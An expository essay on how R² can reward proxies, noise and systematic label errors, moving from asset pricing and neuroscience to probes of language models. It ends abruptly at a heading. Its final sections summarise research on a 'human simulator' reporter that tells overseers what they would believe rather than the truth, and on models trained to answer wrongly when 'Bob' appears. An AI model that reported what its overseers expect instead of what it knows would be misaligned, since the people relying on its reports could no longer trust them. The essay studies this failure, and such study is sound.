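Ten random factors would explain 0.3% of the variance among 3,000 stocks but 42% among 25. If a regression on N stocks already has p columns, adding m random columns will on average explain m/(N − p) of the remaining variance.

In a regression on 3,000 stocks with 40 columns and an R² of 30%, adding ten random columns would raise R² by about 0.24 percentage points. In Lin and colleagues' test, doubling the number of principal components added 0.6 points, so random columns could have produced more than a third of that gain. Doubling the number of learned factors added 1.3 points, which is harder to explain this way. This effect doesn't change the comparison between ten learned factors and ten expert ones, because both add the same number of columns.

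*Adjusted R²* corrects for the number of columns. It equals 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − K − 1), which averages zero for random factors. The correction assumes that a useless factor is equally likely to point in any of the N − 1 directions. This assumption fails badly in another common use of cross-sectional R².

### Average returns and estimated exposures

Asset-pricing researchers often want to know why some investments earn more than others over the long run, so they use R² to measure how well a model explains differences in *average* returns. Averaging returns over time removes the sign problem, because a factor that raises a stock's return one month and lowers it the next contributes little to the average.

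In this research, a factor is usually a time series, such as growth in consumer spending, and each portfolio's exposure to it has to be estimated. The standard method first regresses each portfolio's returns on the factor over time and takes the slope as the portfolio's exposure. A second regression then uses these exposures to predict the portfolios' average returns, and its R² is the published score. The test portfolios are often 25 groups of stocks sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value.

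Lewellen, Nagel and Shanken (2010), in *A skeptical appraisal of asset pricing tests*, argue that a high R² in the second regression can be weak support for a model. They show that R² can be large even when the portfolios have little or no true exposure to the proposed factor. Kleibergen and Zhan (2014) explain why in *Unexplained factors and their effects on second pass R-squared's*.

Portfolios of this kind move together strongly. In one widely used dataset of quarterly returns on the 25 portfolios from 1963 to 1998, three principal components account for 95.5% of the variation. Let β be the 25 × 3 matrix of the portfolios' exposures to the three true factors. If those factors determine average returns, the average returns equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the columns of β.

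Suppose a researcher tests a factor unrelated to the true ones, such as a series of random numbers. In a finite sample, it will correlate slightly with each true factor by chance. Every portfolio's estimated exposure will then include its true exposures multiplied by these chance correlations. The estimated exposures are therefore also close to a weighted sum of the columns of β, plus noise from the individual portfolios that is relatively small when the shared movements are strong.

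Both sides of the second regression now lie almost entirely in the same three dimensions. If a useless factor were equally likely to point in any direction within them, then on average one such factor would explain a third of the variation in average returns, two would explain two-thirds, and three would explain all of it. The K/(N − 1) formula would predict only 4%, 8% and 12.5%.

The exposures may be tiny, but a large coefficient makes up for this, just as it did when the size factor was multiplied by 1,000. A longer sample doesn't remove the problem for a completely useless factor either, because the fitted coefficient grows as the chance correlations shrink.

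Kleibergen and Zhan confirmed this in simulations. They generated returns for 25 portfolios from three true factors, with exposures and variances taken from the real data. Using all three true factors gave an R² close to 1. But one, two or three random factors tended to give a higher R² than a single true factor, and three random factors often gave a higher R² than two true ones. They then changed only the variance of the movements specific to individual portfolios. Multiplying it by 25 brought the R² of three random factors close to zero, and dividing it by 25 made their R² much higher, even though the random factors were equally useless each time.

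They also reexamined published models, and the table below gives five of their results. The first column of figures is the share of the portfolios' variation over time that the factors explain, and the second is the R² for average returns. The last is the share of the *unexplained* variation that lies in its three largest principal components.

| Factors | Variation over time | R² for average returns | Unexplained variation in three components |
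|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 78% | 0.01 | 82.1% |
| Market return, company size and book-to-market factors | 95% | 0.80 | 38.2% |
| Consumption growth, consumption-wealth ratio and their product | 10% | 0.70 | 95.2% |
| Consumption growth, housing collateral and their product | 8.3% | 0.74 | 93.8% |
| Investment growth at financial companies | 0.7% | 0.51 | 94.3% |

The market return explains most of the movement in returns over time but almost none of the difference in average returns. Investment growth at financial companies explains only 0.7% of the movement but has a cross-sectional R² of 0.51. It leaves nearly all the shared movement in the errors of the first regression, and random factors score highly when this happens. Investment growth may still affect average returns, but an R² of 0.51 is poor evidence that it does.

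Kleibergen and Zhan recommend reporting the figure in the last column alongside R². With 25 portfolios, a value of 95% means the shared movements left in the errors are about 20 times as large as the movements specific to single portfolios. At 60% the ratio is about 1.5. They suggest R² is reasonably safe to interpret when the figure is at most about 50% to 60%. Of the five models in the table, only the one with the size and book-to-market factors meets this standard. A simpler check is to test whether the exposures from the first regression differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

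Lewellen and colleagues proposed other remedies. One is to add 30 industry portfolios to the usual 25 so that the test assets have less in common, but Kleibergen and Zhan still found a factor structure in the enlarged set. Another is to use generalised least squares (GLS), which reduces the influence of large shared movements by weighting the second regression by the inverse of the returns' covariance matrix. Useless factors get a low GLS R², but in simulations with realistic average returns, all three true factors together also had a GLS R² well below 1. A high GLS R² is therefore informative, but a low one could come from a good or a bad model.

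Adjusted R² helps very little. If three useless factors produce an R² of 0.70 on 25 portfolios, the adjusted value is still 0.66, because the formula is based on 24 dimensions of variation when the data mostly vary in three.

### Maximising the worst case instead of the average

An average R² can be high even if the factors explain nothing in some periods or places. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, study methods that maximise explained variance in the worst of several domains, such as regions or hospitals. One of these methods is minPCA, which others had proposed earlier for fairness between groups.

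Their example has two domains with three uncorrelated variables each. The variances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first domain and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Limited to one direction, ordinary PCA on the pooled data gives the first variable, which explains 90% of the variance in the first domain and none in the second, an average of 45%. MinPCA gives a mixture of the first and third variables, with squared weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which explains 36% in each domain.

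Fries and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to any new domain whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the original ones. The chosen directions will explain at least as much variance there as in the original domain where they explain the least. When total variance differs greatly between domains, they recommend maximising the smallest *share* of variance explained in any domain, which is closer to R².

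Noise can also distort the comparison. Adding equal noise to every variable in a domain raises the variance that any direction explains there, so minPCA may leave a noisy domain poorly fitted. Fries and colleagues also consider *regret*, the difference between the variance the shared directions explain in a domain and the variance the best directions for that domain would explain. The noise adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out.

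They tested a regret-based method on measurements of the gases and energy that ecosystems exchange with the atmosphere. Across 20 choices of training regions, the method typically raised the explained share of variance by 25.6% in the worst training region and by 16.6% in the worst new region, relative to pooled PCA. It also typically lowered the average share over training regions by 7.5%.

Whether minPCA helps with a proxy depends on how the domains differ. Suppose that in one set of statements popularity accounts for 70% of the variance and truth for 30%. In another, every statement is equally popular, truth again accounts for 30%, and seven unrelated properties account for 10% each. Limited to one direction, pooled PCA selects popularity, which explains 35% on average, while minPCA selects truth, which explains 30% in both sets. But if popularity accounted for 70% in both, minPCA would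 select popularity too. minPCA needs at least one domain in which the proxy varies little, and someone has to know which data belong to which domain.

### Probes refitted for each dataset

Lin and colleagues use the same objective as a researcher who trains a network to produce K features, then fits a new linear probe to them on every dataset. The labels correspond to the stock returns, and each dataset to a day.

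A simple example reproduces the sign problem. Suppose true statements tend to be popular in one dataset and unpopular in another, which consists of common misconceptions and their little-known corrections. A popularity feature correlates with the truth labels at 0.8 in the first dataset and −0.8 in the second. An imperfect truth feature correlates with them at 0.6 in both. The datasets are the same size, and all variables have mean 0 and variance 1.

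| Feature | R², probe refitted on each dataset | R², one probe for both | R² on the second dataset, probe from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.64 | 0 | −1.92 |
| Truth | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Popularity is the better feature when the probe is refitted for each dataset, even though its relation to truth reverses, but truth is the better feature when one probe is used for both. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to number comparisons and found that it also classified Spanish translations. They did not refit the direction, so their test is closer to the last column of the table.

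Refitting is still useful when a feature's scale or average differs between datasets. A compromise is to refit the intercept and the size of the slope but keep the slope's sign the same across datasets.

The number of features matters much more for probes than for stock factors. Refitting a probe on 1,000 statements, using all 768 coordinates of each activation, would give an expected R² of 768/999, or about 0.77, on those same statements even if the activations were random. Scoring the probe on held-out statements exposes this overfitting.

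Held-out statements are less helpful if the data vary in only a few ways, as the 25 portfolios did. Suppose the 1,000 statements cover four topics, and the proportion of true statements differs between topics. A probe with an intercept can predict every topic's average label from three features that each assign a random number to each topic. It will do about equally well on held-out statements from the same topics, though its features can't distinguish true statements from false ones within a topic. To detect this, the researcher has to hold out whole topics and score the probe on them without refitting.

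## Labels with random error

Even a researcher who holds out whole topics and never refits the probe still has to score it against labels that contain mistakes. The simplest mistakes are random. A labeller presses the wrong key, or an instrument's reading fluctuates. Write the label as

Y = Q + e,

where the error e averages zero for every input and is unrelated to Q. No network can predict e from the input, however large the network is. Errors of this kind lower R², but they give no advantage to a proxy.

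### How random error lowers R²

Let F be any feature computed from the input. Since e is uncorrelated with F, the covariance of F with the label equals its covariance with the quantity of interest:

cov(F, Y) = cov(F, Q) + cov(F, e) = cov(F, Q).

The squared correlation with the label is therefore

r²(F, Y) = cov(F, Q)² / (var F × var Y) = r²(F, Q) × (var Q / var Y).

The last ratio is the *reliability*, the share of the label's variance that comes from Q. If Q has a variance of 8 and e has a variance of 2, the reliability is 0.8. A feature whose true R² with Q is 0.6 then has an R² of 0.48 with the labels, and a feature with a true R² of 0.5 has 0.40. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

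The result also holds for 1 − SSE/SST. Random error adds var e to both the mean squared error of every prediction and the variance of the labels, so the measured R² is again the true R² times the reliability. The best possible prediction doesn't change, because the average label for each input still equals the average of Q for that input. With unlimited data, a network trained to maximise R² on these labels would learn the same function as one trained on perfect labels. In the earlier example of the popular misconception, the wrong probe had the higher R² because the raters' errors depended on the statement.

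True/false labels don't quite fit the formula. An error can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so e depends on Q. The conclusion still holds if labellers make mistakes equally often on every statement. For example, if half the statements are true and labellers mislabel a random 10% of all statements, every feature's squared correlation is multiplied by (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64.

Scores on different labels are harder to compare. Suppose truth labels have a reliability of 0.5 and politeness labels 0.9. A truth feature with an observed R² of 0.45 then has a true R² of 0.9, while a politeness feature with an observed R² of 0.63 has a true R² of 0.7.

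### Correcting for unreliable labels

Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect, called the *correction for attenuation*, in 1904. Psychologists often correlate two tests that both contain error, so his formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A feature that a network computes has no measurement error, because the same input always gives the same value. So only the label's reliability matters, and dividing the observed R² by it gives the true R², here 0.48/0.8 = 0.6.

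Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* derives the same loss of correlation and points out that collecting more observations doesn't remove it. A larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the 0.48 but doesn't bring it closer to 0.6.

Estimating the reliability requires at least two labels for some of the items. If two labellers make unrelated errors of the same size, the correlation between their labels equals the reliability of one labeller. Averaging several labellers reduces the error. If r is the reliability of one, the average of k labellers has a reliability of

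kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Four labellers with a reliability of 0.5 each have an average with a reliability of 0.8. Errors that all the labellers share raise the correlation between them just as Q does, so this method counts shared errors as part of Q.

The correction can also go wrong when the reliability estimate is poor. If a researcher underestimated the reliability as 0.45, an observed R² of 0.48 would be corrected to an impossible 1.07.

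### The upper bound on R²

A feature that tracked Q perfectly would have a true R² of 1, so its observed R² would equal the reliability. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derive this limit for biological data in the form

maximum R² ≈ 1 − (average variance of the measurement error) / (variance of the observed labels).

They assume that the labels and errors are normally distributed and that the errors average zero. A model can reach the limit only if its inputs contain everything that determines Q, without noise.

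An earlier bound by other researchers was stricter because it treated a second run of the same experiment as the best possible predictor, which doubles the error variance in the formula. With a reliability of 0.8, it gives a maximum R² of 0.6 instead of 0.8. But the second run has random errors of its own, while a model fitted to many samples can average such errors out. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 data points from a known function, added noise to the labels and trained a standard regression model, then repeated the process 1,000 times. The models' R² on held-out data came close to the new bound and exceeded the old one, but fell well below both when the inputs were noisy too. A model can therefore predict a labeller better than a second labeller does without exploiting the first labeller's mistakes.

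The bound can show whether a low R² comes from the labels or from the model. One of their datasets contained the temperatures at which 5,343 enzymes work best. Repeated measurements of the same enzyme had a typical error of 7.84 °C, and the labels had a standard deviation of 16.32 °C, so the maximum R² was 0.77, but the best model reached only 0.42. Adding the temperature at which each enzyme's organism grows best raised R² to 0.56, on the smaller set of enzymes for which it was known. Removing doubtful measurements then raised the bound from 0.79 to 0.86 and the model's R² from 0.56 to 0.61. The reliability formula predicts this increase for a model whose true R² hasn't changed, since 0.56 × 0.86/0.79 = 0.61, although the cleaning also removed more than half of the enzymes.

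For the melting temperatures of human proteins, the labels had a random error of 5.49 °C and a standard deviation of only 6.57 °C. The upper bound on R² was therefore 0.30, and Li and colleagues suggest that modelling such data may not be worth the effort.

Reducing label noise raises R² more for a good feature than for a poor one. In another simulation, Li and colleagues made the label a sum of ten inputs plus noise and gradually removed the noisiest labels. Models with eight or all ten inputs improved, but models with only two did not. The labels' initial reliability was about 0.67. If cleaning raised it to 0.8, a model with all ten inputs would gain 0.13 in R², while a model with two inputs, whose true R² is 0.2, would gain less than 0.03.

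### An R² above the reliability

If the label errors are random, no feature's R² on fresh data can exceed the labels' reliability, except by chance. A feature that exceeds it by more than chance must be predicting some of the label error.

Suppose two labellers' judgements correlate at 0.8, but only one of them labels the dataset, and that labeller tends to mark long statements as true. This habit accounts for 6% of the variance in the labels. A feature that combines truth with length could get an R² of 0.86 on new statements from the same labeller. With 1,000 new statements, an R² near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01, so 0.86 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

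A small excess over the reliability means little because, as Li and colleagues warn, the bound is itself an estimate, and a model's R² can come out slightly higher. A score below the reliability doesn't rule out that a feature is tracking label error, either. A feature that tracked only the length of the statements would get an R² of 0.06 from the habit, far below 0.8, even though its whole score came from label error. If both labellers had the same habit, their labels would correlate more strongly. This would raise the estimated reliability, and the combined feature would no longer exceed it.

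### Choosing among many features with limited data

Random error leaves the ranking of features unchanged in the whole population, but it can easily change the ranking in a small sample. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 latents on 100 labelled statements. One latent tracks truth with a true R² of 0.2, and the other 999 are unrelated to it. By chance, the best of the unrelated latents will typically have an R² of about 0.11. The useful latent usually ranks first if the labels are perfect, but if their reliability is 0.4, its expected R² drops to 0.08 and an unrelated latent will usually score higher.

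On 100 new statements, the useless winner's expected R² would be about 0.01, the same as for any other useless latent. The useful one would still get about 0.08. A researcher could also label 1,000 statements at the start, in which case the best useless latent would typically reach only 0.012.

Sparse autoencoders make this problem worse because they have so many latents to test. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) searched the 32,768 latents of a Pythia-70M SAE for ones related to whether film reviews were positive. Even if none were related, about 1,600 would pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

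Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active latents on 4,096 sentences and created a random *knockoff* of each one, with the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels. Enkhbayar then fit a regression on the originals and knockoffs together. Knockoffs beat their originals only by chance, so the number of large wins by knockoffs estimates how many originals also won by chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries on average, and 129 latents passed.

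The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for latents that are often exactly zero. A latent can also fail the test because another latent carries the same information, so the other 383 latents may not all be noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. Passing the test doesn't show that a latent tracks the quantity of interest, since a latent that predicted systematic label errors would also pass.

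A flexible network can also memorise the errors. A network that stored the label of every training statement would have a training R² of 1, but if the reliability is 0.8, at least a fifth of that score comes from label error. If new labellers judged the same statements, the stored labels would get an R² of only 0.6 against the new labels, because the two sets of labels contain different errors. A feature that tracked Q would get 0.8. The stored labels would be no use for statements the network had never seen.

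Held-out labels can detect both problems if they don't repeat the errors in the training labels. If the same statement appears with the same wrong label in both the training and the test data, a memorised error counts as a success. The researcher also needs separate data for choosing a feature and for reporting its score, because choosing the best of 1,000 features on the held-out labels brings back the original problem.

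Held-out labels can't show that training gave the network a feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without the usual correction for testing many brain locations, the analysis found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT language model with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. According to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests.

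A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. This can happen without luck, because even random weights can preserve information about which words a sentence contains. The paper recommends checking for this by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results.

### Noise ceilings in brain research

Neuroscientists who compare neural networks with brains rely heavily on noise-corrected scores. They show the same images to an animal and a network, then fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activations. They call the regression's score on held-out images *neural predictivity*. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time it gets the same image, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score this variation allows.

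Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, describe how to estimate it. They divide the repeated presentations of each image into two halves and average the neuron's responses within each half. The correlation between the two averages measures the neuron's reliability. The regression is also noisy, because its coefficients come from noisy responses. They therefore fit it separately to each half and correlate the two sets of predictions. The corrected score is

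(correlation of predictions from one half with responses in the other) / √(correlation between the predictions × correlation between the responses).

Suppose the two sets of responses correlate at 0.64, the two sets of predictions at 0.81, and the predictions from one half correlate with the responses in the other at 0.54. Dividing 0.54 by the geometric mean of the other two correlations, 0.72, gives a corrected correlation of 0.75, which raises R² from 0.29 to 0.56. Feather and colleagues also apply the Spearman–Brown formula to both correlations in the denominator, because each half contains only half the data. This lowers the corrected R² to 0.42. A noise-corrected score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the correction.

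### The case against neural predictivity

Correcting for noise shows how well a model predicts a neuron's average response, but not whether the model works like the brain, which is what many of these researchers want to know. In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue that their field never agreed on what makes a model good, but "simply asserted a proxy", neural predictivity, and then overfitted to it. They open with a case where the best-fitting models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit.

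Schaeffer and Khona had already described a failure of this kind involving *grid cells*. These neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Several groups had reported that networks develop similar units when they learn to track their position from their speed and direction. One group used such networks to predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex with high accuracy, and concluded that the networks were excellent models of that region.

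Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this account in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned to track their position, but few developed anything like grid cells unless the researchers used a training target designed to produce them. Even then, all the grid-like units in a network had the same spacing, which depended on the target's settings. Rodents are thought to have four to eight different spacings.

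A follow-up paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), offers an explanation for the high scores by relating them to the networks' *effective dimensionality*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the activations along their principal components. Ten components with equal variance give a value of 10, while a single component with nearly all the variance gives a value near 1. Predictivity rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective dimensionality in data from mouse entorhinal cortex, and other laboratories found the same pattern in monkey visual cortex and human auditory cortex. A network whose activations vary strongly along many independent directions gives the regression more signals to combine, whether or not the brain computes anything similar. The scores came from held-out data, so correcting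 for noise or collecting new recordings would not remove this advantage.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that image backgrounds may be another proxy in data from Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks networks as models of how the brain recognises objects. A good part of the networks' success at predicting neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex came from these backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that these neurons do respond to features other than the object's category, so a good model should predict those responses too. That is a good reply if the researcher wants to model the activity of this brain area, but a weaker one if the researcher wants a model of object recognition, since a network could get much of its score from something other than recognising objects.

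### Replies from the defenders

Feather and colleagues also respond to the general criticism that researchers have optimised a proxy. They argue that if the field were overfitting to predictivity, scores should keep rising, but scores on several benchmarks have levelled off or fallen as networks improved at other tasks. The largest gains came from real advances in AI. The same models also tend to score well on different measures, including some that involve no fitted regression.

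They also dispute the role of dimensionality. One simple recurrent network predicted the entorhinal data well despite its low effective dimensionality, and they cite studies of vision and hearing in which dimensionality did not explain the scores. Both sides cite the same mathematical theory of neural regression. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it shows that a network can score highly without any meaningful relation to the brain, as long as its activations have the right pattern of variances. Feather and colleagues point out that in this theory the score also depends on how closely the network's main directions match the neural data. The two readings are compatible, because a network's main directions can match the neural data even if its mechanism differs from the brain's.

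Results on controlling neurons give the critics some support. Feather and colleagues argue that a model that reliably predicts a system can also control it, citing experiments in which model-generated images strongly activated chosen neurons. But *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with high predictive accuracy varied dramatically in how well they could control neurons.

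### One brain as the ceiling for another

Feather and colleagues want researchers to report a second ceiling, based on how well one animal's brain predicts another's. The best models of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex already reach about 90% of this ceiling, which Feather and colleagues take as a reason to collect harder datasets.

In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues object to treating differences between brains as noise. Two brains may compute the same thing but represent it in ways that no regression can translate into each other. Suppose 50% of the variance in each person's responses comes from simple features that everyone represents alike, 30% from a complex feature that each person represents differently, and 20% from random variation between trials. Responses from another person's brain can predict only the first 50%. A model with just the simple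 features would reach this between-person ceiling, even though it lacked the complex feature and explained only five-eighths of the non-random variance. Lampinen and colleagues found an example in artificial networks, where a model that could not solve a set of hard tasks matched the networks that solved them more closely than those networks matched one another.

This objection also weakens the argument from agreement between measures. If simple features account for most of the variance in every network and every brain, most measures will give the same models high scores, and scores may level off once networks have learned those features.

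A model can exceed the between-animal ceiling without predicting any noise. Feather and colleagues suggest that some models may resemble an average brain more than any single animal does. Similarly, a model that averages out random errors can predict a labeller better than a second labeller can. Exceeding the ceiling based on repeated trials in the same animal would be more suspicious, because that ceiling corresponds to the reliability.

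*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter test that keeps other animals as the standard. It allows only the kinds of mapping needed to translate one animal's responses into another's, and it requires the mapping to work both ways. A network with many directions that the brain lacks could still predict the brain's responses, but the brain's responses would predict the network's poorly. The test could still miss a complex feature that each animal represents differently, since one animal's responses could not predict that part of another's.

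## Labels with errors the model can predict

Random errors lower every feature's R² by the same factor because no feature can predict them. But many labelling mistakes follow a pattern. People overrate claims that sound familiar, and a program that grades answers may reject correct ones in an unexpected format. If a network can compute the pattern from the input, it can raise its R² by predicting the mistakes.

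Write the label as

Y = Q + B + e,

where B is the part of the error that a network could compute from the input, and e is the random part. The prediction with the highest R² is the average label for each input, E[Y|x]. Since e averages zero for every input,

E[Y|x] = E[Q|x] + B.

A network that maximises R² perfectly therefore reproduces the labellers' systematic mistakes in full.

### A worked example

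Suppose Q and B are uncorrelated and a network can compute both. Q has variance 1, and B and e each have variance 0.5, so the label has variance 2. The R² values in the table are squared correlations.

| Feature | R² against the label | R² against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Q + B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 |

The first feature accounts for 1.5 of the label's 2 units of variance. Its squared correlation with Q is 1²/(1.5 × 1), or 0.67. Training selects it over a feature that tracks Q perfectly, and a researcher who had only the labels would make the same choice.

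Only the part of B unrelated to Q does this damage. If raters exaggerate, so that B = 0.5Q, then Q + B is 1.5Q, which still tracks Q perfectly.

B can also displace Q completely. Suppose a researcher picks the latent with the highest R² from a sparse autoencoder in which one latent tracks Q, another tracks B and none tracks their sum. Each latent's R² is the variance of the quantity it tracks divided by the label's variance, so the B latent scores higher once B's variance exceeds Q's. If B had a variance of 1.5, its latent would get an R² of 0.50 and Q's would get 0.33, so the researcher would choose a latent that has nothing to do with Q.

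A wider representation can hold Q and B separately, but separating them does not raise R². A network gets 0.75 whether it outputs Q and B separately or only their sum. Even when the network separates them, the fitted readout gives each a coefficient of 1, so one cannot tell from the regression which is the error.

### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the label errors are predictable, that the representation can express them, and that the labels are the only influence on what the network learns.

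Whether a model can predict label errors depends on how the labels were made. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, labelled models' answers as right or wrong by comparing their text with a reference answer. One of their datasets, PopQA, asks about obscure people and things, and the models often replied by asking which one was meant. The comparison marked these replies as wrong. A probe trained on such labels could predict many of these errors just by detecting that the reply was a question, whereas it would have no such cue for a labeller's accidental mistakes.

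The representation also has to contain the error, and it may contain a proxy at earlier layers than the quantity of interest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 rated false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. The labels were the same at every layer, so correcting them would not have fixed the early probes.

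The formula for E[Y|x] describes the best possible score, but a particular training run may not reach it. Training also depends on things other than the labels, such as the network's starting weights and any penalty on large weights, and these matter most when systematic mistakes are rare. Suppose half the statements are true and labellers make predictable mistakes on 1% of statements, equally often on true and false ones. A perfect truth feature gets an R² of 0.96, and one that also copies the mistakes gets 1.00. If the mistakes affect one statement in 10,000, the difference is only 0.0004, and training could well produce the truth feature if it is easier to learn.

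### Health costs as a label for health needs

The clearest measured case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals use to select patients for extra help, such as more appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. The hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicts how much each patient's care will cost over the next year. Cost seems a sensible label because sicker people usually cost more, but it also depends on how easily people can get care and how much they trust doctors.

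Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, along with their costs and medical records. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrols patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

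The difference arises because Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 less per year. In the notation above, this shortfall is part of B. The program's inputs exclude race, but they include the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, which can carry much of the same information. Removing a sensitive input doesn't help if the network can predict the label error from the remaining inputs.

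Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
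| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who tested the models on total costs would choose the first, which captured the fewest chronic conditions. The three labels look similar by ordinary measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label, because doctors can't diagnose patients they don't see. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in health may be larger.

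### The human simulator

Hospitals could check their predictions against medical records, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI system that understands things its labellers can't check. In their example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People watch the videos and supply the labels.

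Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which turns the predictor's information about the vault into plain answers. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it's still there. Here Q is the truth about the vault, and B is the difference between the truth and what a viewer would believe.

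If a fake fools the labellers during training, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it copies their mistake. If they label every training video correctly, both reporters get the same loss. Christiano and colleagues consider this tie the deeper problem. They think label errors may be manageable, for instance by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, or by training an AI to point out how the person might be mistaken.

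Christiano and colleagues treat the human simulator as a possible failure and don't try to estimate its probability. They reject any training method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. Training could still favour the direct translator if it were simpler to learn.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested a small version of the tie in language models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, then applied them to Bob's. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in score between truthful and untruthful contexts. When fitted only to Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% on average, but only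 40% on a set of science questions.

Those probes were trained on correct labels. Other probes, trained on Bob's wrong labels, did not switch to the truth on Alice's prompts, even though the model's output there was correct. This is consistent with the formula for E[Y|x], under which a probe trained on systematic mistakes learns them.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

Another response is to avoid human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

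[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from setting both to 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning an animal, the loss is zero when p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions with the property, and p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1 for the rest.

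They then tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to chance, 50%, when the words were added. Principal component analysis and a clustering method separated the prompts by the added word, as did CCS from many of its random starting points. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

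Using principal component analysis here is like being the researcher who can keep only one latent. The activations contained both the sentiment and the added word, but the word accounted for more of the variation.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe in the Alice experiment might detect only whether Alice's word matches the last word of the prompt, not a representation of a belief. The distractor didn't always determine the result. In another experiment, where Alice disliked capitalism and so gave wrong answers only about companies, principal component analysis still found the right topic, but almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's answers. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in every experiment.

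### Correct labels can still produce the wrong feature

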